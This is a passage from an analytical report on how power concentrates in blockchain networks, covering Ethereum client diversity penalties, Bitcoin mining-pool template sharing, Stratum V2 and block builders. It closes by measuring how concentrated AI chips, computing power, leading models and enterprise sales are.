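The formula supports the larger figure and also explains the 40 days. If 84% of stake disappears, the chain can finalize again only when the remaining 16% makes up two-thirds of what is left. The absent stake must therefore shrink from 84% of the original total to 8%, a loss of just over 90%, which takes 39.5 days. More generally, if a client with share m fails and its users never return, they have a fraction (1 − m)/(2m) of their stake left when the chain finalizes again.

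| Failed client's share | Days until finality returns | Stake its users lose |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | finality never stops | ordinary penalties only |
| 40% | 14 | 25% |
| 45% | 18 | 39% |
| 50% | 21 | 50% |
| 67% | 30 | 75% |
| 84% | 40 | 90% |

With Geth at 84%, the leak would have destroyed about 76% of all staked ether. Superphiz, who had earlier campaigned for the 22% pledge, put the loss at more than 80%.

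The table leaves out forced exits. The rules remove a validator once its stake falls to about 16 ether, which takes a 32-ether validator nearly three weeks. Validators can still lose more than half their stake, because only 256 ether can leave per epoch and they keep losing stake while they queue. If 84% of today's stake were absent, all in 32-ether validators, only about 6% of them would get out by day 40. *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) proposed roughly quadrupling the exit rate, which would raise that to about a quarter. The same 16-ether threshold applies to a 2,048-ether validator, which would have to lose more than 99% of its stake before the rules forced it out.

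Feeney's figure applies to the worst kind of bug, in which Geth leads operators to finalize a false chain. eth2book's *Diversity* concludes that those operators could only stop validating and wait to leave. If Geth simply crashed, operators could install another client within a day and lose almost nothing.

### Why so many people ran Geth anyway

Even a tiny chance of a 90% loss should have deterred stakers from using Geth. If Geth's better performance raised rewards by 1%, a difference that big stakers reportedly cared about, it would add 0.035% of stake a year at the 3.5% annual yield Feeney mentioned. A staker who expected to bear the full loss should have refused that gain if they expected the disaster more than once in about 2,600 years.

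Nobody could estimate such a small probability, and Geth had long been reliable, so many operators may have treated the risk as zero. Some, like Coinbase, also said they had no suitable alternative.

Many operators would also have lost mostly other people's money. An operator that keeps 10% of a 3.5% yield earns 0.35% of its customers' stake a year. If a disaster wiped out ten years of that income, the operator would lose the equivalent of 3.5% of the stake, while its customers would lose 90% of it. Customers could have demanded safer software, but few would have known which client their staking service ran.

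Operators may also have expected a rescue. A failure on this scale would have ruined customers of the largest exchanges and staking services, and Ethereum's developers would have faced enormous pressure to change the rules. As one option, eth2book considers copying the bug into every other client so that the false chain becomes the official one, but it points out that this would be very unfair to people who had run correct software, and impossible for many bugs. Still, it is hard to believe that a penalty would be enforced if it ruined most of a network, as the objection to mass slashing on Holesky suggests.

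We can only guess how much each of these reasons mattered, but the penalties clearly had little effect by themselves. A commenter on an Ethereum research forum, responding to a proposal for new penalties, called the existing leak penalty "massive" but said it had done little for client diversity. Geth's share began to fall in January 2024 when campaigners publicised what the rules could do, though the rules themselves stayed the same. By inference, an AI developer might find it easy to ignore a fine that would ruin it only after a catastrophe, for the same reasons.

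### Charging for shared failures every day

Two months after the alarm about Geth, Buterin proposed a penalty that operators would notice during normal operation. His *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (2024) notes that large stakers often run many validators on one computer or internet connection, so a single fault makes all of them miss votes together. If the penalty for a missed vote rose with the number of other validators missing at that moment, large stakers would pay more when their validators failed together, and the software would not need to identify who owned each validator.

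Buterin first checked whether validators run by the same operator fail together. He counted pairs of validators from the same known operator that missed a vote in the same slot, then repeated the count with each operator's validators replaced by random ones with similar failure rates. Brief lapses produced 14.9 million pairs, 78% more than the 8.4 million in the comparison. For longer outages the excess was only 7%, so the evidence that validators fail together is much stronger for brief lapses.

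Buterin then simulated a simple rule that scaled the penalty in each slot by the ratio of its misses to the average for the previous 32 slots, up to four times the usual amount. This version would have done little to close the gap between smaller stakers and the biggest ones. Stakers with 10 to 300 validators lost 1.42 times as much as the biggest stakers under ordinary penalties and 1.40 times as much under the new rule. Buterin described this as a drop from about 1.4 to 1.3, but the published drop is smaller. With a stricter deadline for votes, the ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.10.

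Other forum members doubted that it would favour small stakers at all. One home staker pointed out that large operators save mainly on maintenance, because once they have automated monitoring, upgrades and repairs, they can cheaply copy the set-up to a separate machine. Another noted that professionals can afford round-the-clock staff and several clients, and that validators in Africa or Latin America, which already miss votes more often, might pay higher penalties because of their location.

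Buterin accepted that big pools might spread out their machines without giving up any control, but thought the extra cost would still help smaller competitors. He considered political decentralization "very hard or impossible to incentivize in-protocol". The rule can reward an owner for using separate machines, but it can't detect whether those machines have separate owners.

dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, turned the idea into a formal proposal, with Buterin among the authors. Its first version turned out to do almost nothing. A shared outage of any size or length would have cost at most a few percent more than under the existing rules. By May 2026 the proposal had the status "Stagnant".

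 Its authors revived it in the summer of 2026 with a much stronger formula:

penalty factor = min(1 + 765e, 256)

Here e is the amount by which the absent share of stake exceeds its recent average. That average adjusts slowly, taking about six days to cover half of any change. The factor multiplies one part of the penalty for validators that cast no timely vote at all. It reaches its maximum when e is one third of stake, about where the inactivity leak takes over. dapplion and colleagues say that correlated absences below that level carry no extra penalty under the current rules.

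A validator that fails alone for a day would still lose about one day's rewards. If 10% of stake failed with it, it would lose about three and a half weeks' rewards, and if 20% did, about seven weeks'. The penalty is heaviest at the start of an outage, so people who are slow to repair lose little more than those who are quick. The proposal also tests both versions on past outages.

| Outage | First version, compared with current cost | Revised version, compared with current cost | Income lost under revised version |
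|---|---|---|---|
| Finality failures, May 2023 | 1.16 times | 79 times | 1.9 days |
| Besu, January 2024 | 1.04 times | 3.4 times | 4 hours |
| Nethermind, January 2024 | 1.01 times | 14 times | 21 hours |
| Prysm, December 2025 | 1.01 times | 45 times | 4.7 days |

A client that improves rewards by 1% earns its user about 3.7 extra days of income a year. One outage a year like Prysm's would more than cancel that gain, so the revised penalty might well influence a careful operator's choice of client.

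The penalty would also hit some validators by accident. A validator offline for six hours while 40% of the network was down would lose about three weeks' rewards. One critic on the forum objected to penalizing honest validators for a correlation they hadn't chosen. The reply was that every validator can choose a less common client.

Ethereum's developers have turned down the proposal for Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam, though its supporters can try again for a later upgrade. The official list for Hegotá, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), records the decision. Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) rated 62 changes proposed for Hegotá and gave this one an average of 0.83 out of 4. The Foundation's team wanted to keep the upgrade small and thought this change would add complexity without serving priorities such as protection against quantum computers.

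### Paying people to run rare clients

Rewarding validators for running minority clients would be more direct, but validators can fake evidence of what they run. In *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks*, Ron, He and Monperrus (2024) built a prototype meant to prevent this. It records a digital fingerprint of a distinctive piece of each approved client's code. A validator then runs that piece in a protected part of a processor, or in software that produces a mathematical proof of what it ran. A program on the blockchain checks the proof, updates its count of clients and pays the validator.

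If there are n approved clients, the payment for using one with share x is

r = r_max − (r_max − r_min) × nx, for x up to 1/n.

With five clients, the payment to a client's users would fall steadily as its share rose from zero to 20%. Above 20%, they would get only a token amount for reporting which client they ran.

Ron and colleagues tested the scheme on a small network with 12 validators and three clients, one of which began with 83% of the validators. The clients' shares became more equal. This was close to guaranteed, because the validators always chose the client that paid most. Real operators are much slower to trust a new client.

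The test also exposed a weakness in the scheme. Its three clients were slightly altered copies of Lighthouse, which would presumably share nearly all of Lighthouse's bugs, but the program counted them as different and paid for the variety. On a real network, people would have to decide which clients were different enough to deserve a reward. Because proving the execution of a whole client is impractical, an operator might also collect the reward by running only the fingerprinted piece of a rare client and using a popular client for everything else. Nothing like this scheme is on the list for Hegotá.

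### Cardano's cap on pool size

Cardano, another proof-of-stake blockchain, limits the rewards of large pools. Its rules set a target number of pools, k. A pool's rewards rise with its stake until it has 1/k of the total and then stop rising, so anyone who joins a full pool reduces the return for every member. Cardano raised k from 150 to 500 in December 2020, which lowered the cap from about 0.67% to 0.2%.

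The theory behind the cap comes from Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues, in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*. They showed that self-interested participants could settle into k pools of equal size, with nobody able to gain by moving. They also foresaw that one operator might open several pools, so their scheme pays a bonus for stake that operators pledge from their own funds. For a full pool, rewards are proportional to

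1 + a × (pledge / cap),

and Cardano set a at 0.3. Suppose an operator's pledge is 1% of the cap. The bonus is then 0.3%. If the operator splits the pledge between two pools, each gets a bonus of 0.15%. Opening the second pool therefore costs about 0.15% of the first pool's rewards and doubles the operator's business, provided that enough customers join. The bonus is a serious deterrent only for operators rich enough to fill much of a pool themselves. For them it can be as high as 30%, and they would lose half of it by splitting.

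Large operators responded to this arithmetic by running many pools. The exchange Binance, for example, has run dozens on Cardano. Counting pools therefore makes Cardano look more decentralized than counting owners would.

A cap on each account restrains an owner only if another account costs more to open than it earns. Ethereum's limit shows this, although it was never meant to hold back large owners. Until the Pectra upgrade, a validator could earn rewards on no more than 32 ether, so Coinbase ran many validators, 48,000 in early 2022. To make splitting holdings across accounts expensive, a blockchain would need the Sybil cost that Kwon and colleagues described, which it can't impose without knowing who the owners are.

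An owner can't avoid a correlation penalty just by splitting stake among validators, because the penalty is based on all the stake that fails together, whoever owns it. As Buterin pointed out, 4,000 ether that fails at once would incur the same penalty whether it was in one validator or 125. The owner can still avoid the penalty by giving each group of validators its own machines, software and internet connection. That makes the network less likely to fail all at once, but the owner keeps just as many votes.

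### Monero's fight against specialised chips

Monero's developers tried to stop anyone from gaining a large cost advantage, which leads directly to concentration in Arnosti and Weinberg's model. In early 2018 the chip maker Bitmain announced a machine designed for Monero's puzzle. The developers changed the puzzle that April, which made the machine useless for mining Monero, and the hashrate fell sharply. The drop suggests that specialised machines had already been mining Monero unannounced, though hashrates for different puzzles are not exactly comparable.

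The developers changed the puzzle again in October 2018 and March 2019. In November 2019 they adopted RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated programs, the kind of varied work ordinary processors are built for. Bitmain began selling a machine for RandomX in 2023, but its advantage over a good PC processor was far smaller than the advantage specialised chips have in Bitcoin.

RandomX therefore seems to have kept mining open to people with ordinary computers. It did not stop them from joining large pools, because a small miner's income is just as irregular on a PC as on a specialised chip. One pool, MineXMR, reached 44% of the hashrate in 2022, more than two years after Monero adopted RandomX. RandomX also did not limit how many ordinary processors one party could own or hire, and in 2025 Qubic assembled nearly a quarter of Monero's mining power by paying the owners of such processors.

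## Who decides what goes into a block

Qubic's miners owned their processors, but Qubic chose what they worked on. Most pools also choose their miners' work, by writing the block template, a draft block that contains the transactions and specifies which earlier block it will follow. A pool that writes templates for half of the hashrate can therefore exclude transactions or replace recent blocks using machines it does not own. If the miners wrote the templates, the pool would mainly divide the rewards among them.

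Pools have already used this power to exclude transactions. In May 2021 Marathon Digital, an American mining company, began leaving out payments from addresses under US sanctions. One of its blocks earned $2,903 in fees when neighbouring blocks earned about $17,500, according to *Block Template Construction*, a guide from the makers of Spark, a Bitcoin payment system. Marathon dropped the policy within a month, after a public outcry. F2Pool admitted in late 2023 that it ran a similar filter and said it would switch it off. About a year later b10c, the Bitcoin developer who tracks pool shares, found fifteen more sanctioned transactions missing from blocks and concluded that F2Pool might have resumed filtering.

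Other pools soon included the missing transactions. If pools with a share q of the hashrate leave out a transaction, it waits 1/(1 − q) blocks on average. Pools with 40% of the hashrate would lengthen the average wait from 10 minutes to 17, and pools with 70% would lengthen it to 33. To exclude the transaction permanently, they would need a majority and would also have to reject other pools' blocks that contain it. The number of separate parties that write templates therefore matters.

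### Pools that pass on another pool's work

A proxy pool sends its miners another pool's templates under its own name. The blockchain does not show this, because a pool's name and payment address are in the block's first transaction, which the proxy can replace without changing the other transactions. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), b10c looked instead at the jobs that pools send to their miners.

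Bitcoin combines the digital fingerprints of a block's transactions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint stands for the whole block. A miner can complete this calculation with only the first transaction and about a dozen intermediate fingerprints, called Merkle branches, so a job includes these instead of listing every transaction in the template. The first branch covers one transaction, the second covers two, the third four, and so on. Changing or reordering transactions changes the branches that cover them, so two pools that send out identical branches are almost certainly using the same template.

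b10c gave each branch twice the weight of the one before, since it covers twice as many transactions. In a job with l branches, a match at position i adds

(1/2)^(1 + l − i)

to the similarity score. If all the branches match, the score is close to 100%. If only the first seven of ten match, it is about 12.5%, because the last three cover most of the block. From June to mid-September 2024, b10c recorded 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations and compared the latest ones every five minutes.

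| Pools compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| AntPool and Poolin | 99% |
| AntPool and BTC.com | 98% |
| SecPool and SigmaPool | 97% |
| Braiins and Ultimus | 89% |
| SpiderPool and Binance Pool | 81% |
| Braiins and AntPool | 32% |
| OCEAN (standard software) and CKPool | 1% |

The last row shows what to expect from two pools that run ordinary software independently. They see mostly the same waiting transactions, but small differences make nearly all the large branches differ. By that standard, even 32% is suspiciously high. b10c suggested that Braiins and AntPool might use separate nodes that are connected to each other and give priority to the same low-fee transactions.

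Some pools also changed templates abruptly. BTC.com used the same template as Braiins and Ultimus for about a day in June, and in August Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's template to AntPool's. These changes would be odd if the pools wrote their own templates.

More evidence came from a bug in March 2025, when a developer known as boerst noticed that AntPool and four smaller pools were sending out jobs for invalid blocks. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025) concluded that the fault was probably in AntPool's code, which would explain why pools that used AntPool's jobs had it too.

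The pools' finances also suggest a connection, but they are weaker evidence of who writes the templates. TFTC, a Bitcoin media company, reported in 2024 that one custodian controlled the reward addresses of at least nine pools, which together had 47% of the hashrate. F2Pool's rewards had moved in the same transaction as AntPool's, but F2Pool's templates did not resemble any other pool's, so pools can evidently share a custodian and still choose their own transactions.

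The match between the pools' jobs was measured directly, but the claim that AntPool supplies them is inferred. The inference is strong for Poolin and BTC.com (now called CloverPool) and weaker for Braiins. b10c wrote that it was "not proven" that one entity was behind all the linked pools. However, *AntPool & Friends*, a page of b10c's charts on mainnet.observer, states as fact that the smaller pools pass on AntPool's jobs and run no nodes of their own to write templates. It lists the suspected pools as Poolin, Braiins, Ultimus, Binance Pool, SecPool, SigmaPool, Rawpool, Luxor, CloverPool and Mining Squared.

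The size of the group depends on how much evidence one requires. In the month before b10c's 2024 analysis, AntPool found 24.8% of blocks under its own name. The share rises to 26% if we add only BTC.com and Poolin, whose templates were practically identical to AntPool's. All nine pools with some link to one another found 37.6%. b10c later estimated the share of AntPool and its suspected proxies at about 40% for the first half of 2024 and just over 30% for April 2025. If they count as one, six template makers produced more than 95% of Bitcoin's blocks.

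Based on b10c's pool shares for April 2025, the five largest pools add about 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which would make mining moderately concentrated. Counting AntPool's suspected proxies as part of AntPool raises the figure above 2,100, which is in the highly concentrated range.

The estimate has since become more uncertain. b10c included SpiderPool among the nine linked pools in 2024 but left it off the 2025 list for lack of evidence. By May 2026 SpiderPool had 10.5% of the hashrate, so misclassifying it would shift the group's total by about ten percentage points.

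The other suspected pools no longer follow AntPool exactly either. In July 2026, F2Pool found two competing blocks. Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and CloverPool all switched from one to the other after about seven seconds, but AntPool did not, according to the forum thread *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026). When the group split over a similar pair of blocks in August, b10c suspected that Poolin's server was getting its templates from a different node than AntPool's, probably one connected to it (*SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, 2026). The small pools may therefore still share a source, but it is unclear who runs it.

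Outsiders can also only guess why a pool would give up control of its templates. A small pool's income is irregular for the same reason a small miner's is, so it may want steady payments from a large partner. By inference, a company that sells another developer's AI model under its own name is in a similar position. Outsiders could try to detect such reselling by comparing the two products' answers, but separately trained models can also give similar answers.

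### How miners can write their own templates

Most pools communicate with miners through Stratum V1, a system from 2012 under which miners can't see or change the transactions they work on. Its successor, Stratum V2, has an optional feature called job declaration. The official specification, Stratum V2's *Job Declaration Protocol*, describes the process:

1. The miner runs a Bitcoin node, which selects transactions and drafts a block.
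2. The miner's software asks the pool for a token, and the pool sends one along with the address that must receive the reward.
3. The miner declares the job to the pool. In "full-template" mode the miner lists every transaction, and the pool can ask for the contents of any it has not seen. In "coinbase-only" mode the pool sees how much the block would pay but not which transactions are in it.
4. The machines start work immediately. The software saves their near-misses, which prove how much work they have done, until the pool accepts the job.
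5. If a machine finds a block, the miner can publish it without waiting for the pool.
6. If the pool rejects the job or refuses to credit the work, the software moves to another pool, or to solo mining as a last resort.

Coinbase-only mode prevents the pool from filtering transactions it dislikes, but lets a dishonest miner claim credit for fees that the block would not earn. In full-template mode the pool can check the fees, but it can also reject a template because of its contents. The miner would at least know about the rejection and could switch to another pool, if one would accept the template.

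A small pool called OCEAN developed an alternative, DATUM. The miner runs a program called a gateway beside a Bitcoin node. The gateway gets a template from the node, divides the work among the miner's machines, and sends any finished block straight to the network. According to OCEAN's *datum_gateway v0.2.6beta*, the pool coordinates how members split the reward but does not create their work. However, No BS Bitcoin's *DATUM Gateway v0.2-beta Released* reported that OCEAN would check miners' blocks for errors during the test phase and see less of the templates later.

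P2Pool, a mining pool now used mainly for Monero, has no operator. Its members maintain a second, faster blockchain that records shares, which are solutions to an easier version of Monero's puzzle. Each member writes a block template that divides the reward among the finders of recent shares. The other members check the division and ignore any share with an incorrect one. When a share also solves Monero's full puzzle, it becomes a Monero block and pays those finders directly.

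This gives small miners a steadier income without a manager. P2Pool's members together find a share about every ten seconds, so a miner with a thousandth of the pool's computing power would find one about every three hours. If P2Pool had 10% of Monero's hashrate, the same miner working alone would find a Monero block about once every two weeks.

Few miners left MineXMR when users urged them to in 2022, even though P2Pool was already running on Monero and charged no fee. The usual P2Pool set-up requires each miner to run a Monero node, which is more trouble than typing in a pool's address.

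### What pools have pledged and what miners do

In May 2026 the group that promotes Stratum V2 announced seven new members, including Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool and SpiderPool. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin mining pools with 75% of BTC hashrate join open standard* (2026) reported that the seven had "agreed to adopt" the standard. Atlas21's *Stratum V2* (2026) reported only that they had joined the working group to speed up adoption.

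A pool that keeps the larger promise could still write every template. Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail* calls the miners' choice of transactions "optional for pools and miners", so a pool can adopt the main part of the system, which is faster and more secure, and leave out job declaration.

Miners still rarely write their own templates. On 25 June 2026 the mining company GoMining produced the first known Bitcoin block from a template declared through Stratum V2, according to DMND, the small pool it used. GoMining had a commercial reason to choose the transactions itself, because some came from its own payment system. Spark put the share of blocks built from miners' own templates at under 3% in mid-2026 but did not explain how it got that figure.

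OCEAN's size gives a rough ceiling for late 2026. In mid-November it had about 40 exahashes per second, according to a Chinese-language report, 品傳媒's *6.4萬台比特幣礦機遭劫持 13 EH/s算力被導向OCEAN礦池、攻擊者未挖出區塊* (2026). The whole network averaged 1,038 over the following two weeks, by the count in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). OCEAN therefore had about 4%, and some of its miners use the pool's own templates. DMND had less than 1% in mid-2026, so miners in shared pools probably wrote the templates for no more than about 5% of blocks. (MARA's pool, with another 5% or so, is private, so the question of taking control from outside miners hardly arises there.)

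According to Spark, the working group projected that Stratum V2 might reach 40 to 60% of the hashrate by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely. On 25 November, Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* reported that the vast majority of Bitcoin's hashrate still used unencrypted Stratum V1 connections.

Braiins was warning about thieves who had rerouted internet traffic and posed as mining pools. On 20 November they hit more than a thousand mining sites in the same second. Stratum V2 prevents this by encrypting the connection and verifying the pool's identity. Adding standard encryption to Stratum V1 also prevents it if the miner checks the pool's certificate. Braiins offers products that fix the problem, so it has an interest in raising the alarm. The thefts may well speed up adoption of Stratum V2, but they give pools no reason to let miners choose the transactions.

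### Who gains and who pays

Most miners have little to gain financially from writing templates. According to BTC Mining Markets, transaction fees added only 0.61% to what miners earned from newly created coins in the second half of November 2026, so even the best choice of transactions could hardly raise a miner's income. A miner who writes templates also has to run and maintain a Bitcoin node.

That cost is trivial for a large company, which can use one declared template for a site with hundreds of thousands of machines, but it is a burden for a home miner. Job declaration would therefore probably shift decisions from pools to large mining companies before it helped individuals much. That could still be a big improvement, since many separate companies may mine through one pool.

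Pools would lose some business. ViaBTC offers a service that speeds up chosen transactions, and Marathon has one that accepts unusual transactions directly, but neither can promise much if miners write the templates. *PPLNS with job declaration* (2024) notes that pools would also have to credit miners for templates that collect less in fees, perhaps because of a poor internet connection. At November's fee levels, even a template with no fee-paying transactions would cost a pool only about 0.6% of the reward. That cost will grow if fees make up more of miners' income, which many expect because the number of new coins per block halves about every four years.

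The change mainly benefits Bitcoin's users, who pay nothing towards it. Client diversity has the same problem, but here a pool can at least see who is helping and reward them. OCEAN charges miners who use DATUM half its usual fee, according to its *The Origins of DATUM*. At a pool with a 2% fee, the same discount would be worth 1% of a miner's income, more than all the transaction fees in a typical block that November.

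### A miner overrules its pool

A dispute over BIP-110 in August 2026 tested whether these designs let miners disagree with their pool. BIP-110 was a proposal to restrict, for about a year, the storage of pictures, text and other non-financial data in Bitcoin transactions. Miners could support it by setting a marker in their blocks. OCEAN, whose technical chief Luke Dashjr had written the original draft, began setting the marker by default in July.

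In the last full voting period, 51 of 2,016 blocks carried the marker, but 1,109 were needed. All 51 came from OCEAN, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. Before the deadline, DMND had argued in *Miner Signaling via DMND Stratum V2* that such counts measure the opinions of pool operators, because most miners have no way to express their own. This seems right, though DMND was advertising a service that let miners signal for themselves.

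On 8 August the proposal's supporters began rejecting blocks without the marker, which split the chain. Within an hour a miner in the OCEAN pool had found a block on the main chain, according to the timeline in b10c's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026). The miner, a company called Simple Mining, had used DATUM to overrule the pool and omit the marker while still mining through the pool (CoinDesk's *This bitcoin miner rejected BIP-110 despite mining through a pool* (2026)).

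Other miners had left the choice of template to OCEAN, whose defaults directed them to the breakaway chain for about 18 hours without their realising it. That chain stalled after two blocks, and they lost income until the pool changed course. OCEAN promised them refunds of about 0.3 bitcoin in total, roughly what 0.1% of the network would have earned in that time. OCEAN had found 3.4% of recent blocks, so most of its miners must have been using DATUM or one of the pool's other servers by then.

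### Ethereum's block builders

Ethereum also separated choosing transactions from the other work of producing a block, but its aim was to protect small validators. Finding profitable ways to order a block's transactions, such as buying a token just before a large purchase pushes up the price, takes specialists and fast connections. If every validator had to do this alone, large staking services would earn more per coin than people staking at home, and would grow faster.

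Most validators therefore auction off the job. Specialist builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have them proposed. A relay checks the blocks and shows the validator the best bid and a short summary of its block, but not the contents, so the validator can't copy the builder's ideas. Once the validator signs the summary, the relay publishes the full block and the validator receives the payment. Someone with a single validator can get the same bid for a block as Coinbase would. By early December 2025, outside builders were making about 90% of Ethereum's blocks, according to Data Always.

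The auction made validators more equal, but block building became concentrated. In late 2024, two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, made most of Ethereum's blocks. A major reason is that wallets send many transactions privately to builders to protect customers from traders who would exploit them. MetaMask, a popular wallet, normally sends more than 99% of its customers' token trades this way. A builder with more private transactions can make more valuable blocks, bid more and win more auctions. Wallets then have more reason to send it transactions, because it is more likely to get them into a block soon. This suggests that rules that help small AI companies compete by letting them rent a leading model could also strengthen the few developers that supply those models.

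Validators can still build blocks themselves, which limits the builders' power. During Prysm's failure in December 2025, client software cut off outside builders, so validators built their own blocks, and wallets sent transactions through the public network. Data Always found that traders exploited only three of MetaMask's trades then, costing customers $49 in total. But the outage was brief and the market was quiet, and Data Always expected that traders would have adapted if it had lasted longer.

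The roughly 10% of blocks that validators build themselves in normal times also provide some protection. If every outside builder refused a transaction, it would wait about ten slots on average, or two minutes, for a validator willing to include it. That protection would shrink if more validators relied on outside builders.

Ethereum's developers plan to write the auction into the protocol's rules in the Glamsterdam upgrade. Validators would no longer need relays, and client software could detect whether a builder or a validator had caused a missed block. But the change would not limit any builder's share, so it may do little to reduce concentration.

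Another approach is to spread one builder's work over several operators. In late 2024 Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the client developer Nethermind launched BuilderNet, in which operators run shared building software on protected hardware and pool the transactions they receive. This could weaken the advantage a builder gets from receiving more private transactions than its rivals, but joining is voluntary.

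A proposal called FOCIL would limit a dominant builder's ability to exclude transactions. For each block, a small, randomly chosen group of validators would publish lists of waiting transactions. Other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left out a valid listed transaction when there was room for it. Builders would still order transactions and keep the profits from doing so. FOCIL would not help with transactions that users send privately to builders, because the validators who write the lists can't see them. Developers left FOCIL out of the Glamsterdam upgrade and have considered it for the next one, Hegotá.

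## How concentrated AI development is at each layer

Ethereum's auction made validators more equal while the builders who supply their blocks became more concentrated, so no single number can describe how evenly power is spread on that network, and the same is true of AI. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a forum essay, separates who develops the leading models, who sells access to them, and who decides what they do. Two more layers lie underneath, the chips that run the models and the data centres that hold the chips. Nvidia dominates chips, a few cloud companies own a growing majority of the computing power, and the leaders in models and sales have changed.

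### Chips and data centres

*Relative AI Computational Power*, a February 2026 note from the bank MUFG, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models, at more than 80%. An 80% share alone adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), more than three times the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

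Google has become a serious challenger to Nvidia with its own chips, called TPUs, which it obtains through Broadcom. *Data Insights*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. They had as much computing power as about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so Nvidia's share may well have fallen since February.

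Nvidia is less dominant in China, where American export controls limit what it can sell. It had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Chinese chipmakers had 41%, including about a fifth of the market for Huawei. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,500, which is still high but far below the world figure.

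More companies own data centres than design leading chips, but ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch summary puts their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the exact level is uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. If the other four split their combined 46% equally, the five would add about 1,150 points to the HHI, and any less even split would add more. Ownership is therefore at least moderately concentrated.

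### Who uses the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google rents out many of the chips it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimated the chips that five leading American developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used (thousands of H100s) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
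|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch often has to estimate computing power from electricity capacity or spending. For Google and Meta, it must also guess how much of the parent company's computing power goes to the AI lab. Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have had the most computing power.

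The five shares give an HHI of about 2,220. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so these developers were close to balanced. Together they used only about 38% of the roughly 16 million H100s' worth of computing power that Epoch thinks was running at the time. Measured against that total, their shares add only about 325 points to the HHI. This lower figure understates concentration among AI developers, because part of the remaining computing power goes to jobs such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements, not to building rivals to GPT or Claude.

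The balance may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and both were adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch's simple illustration, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. By then they could grow only as fast as chip production allowed, unless they took chips from others.

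Anthropic has probably been catching up with OpenAI. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion that year.

### Who has the best models

Three companies have held the lead in AI capability in less than two years. Google led Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, in March 2025. OpenAI led it in April, Google again in November and OpenAI again in December. By November 2026 the leader was Anthropic. That month Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

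Other developers follow some months behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, the best of these at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the leading closed models could do six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated the general gap at nine to twelve months. The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed, but it evidently hasn't become very large.

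Leadership among open-weight developers has also changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60% of downloads. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

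The most downloaded account that year, with 16.4% of downloads, belonged to a group that mainly repackages other developers' models in compressed form. Counting it as an independent developer would repeat the mistake Bitcoin trackers make when they count a proxy pool separately from the pool whose templates it uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated shares that credit each download to the original model's developer.

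### Who sells the most

The best-known figures for sales to businesses come from investors in the companies being compared. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025. Their use of models, weighted by the size of each customer's operations, was 32% Anthropic, 25% OpenAI, 20% Google, 9% Meta and 1% DeepSeek. The squares of those shares add up to 2,131. The unlisted 13% would add at most 169, so the HHI was between about 2,130 and 2,300, which indicates a highly concentrated market.

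At the end of 2025, Menlo published figures for spending instead of use. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, but the market was still highly concentrated: the two companies alone accounted for 2,644 points of the HHI in 2023 and 2,329 in 2025.

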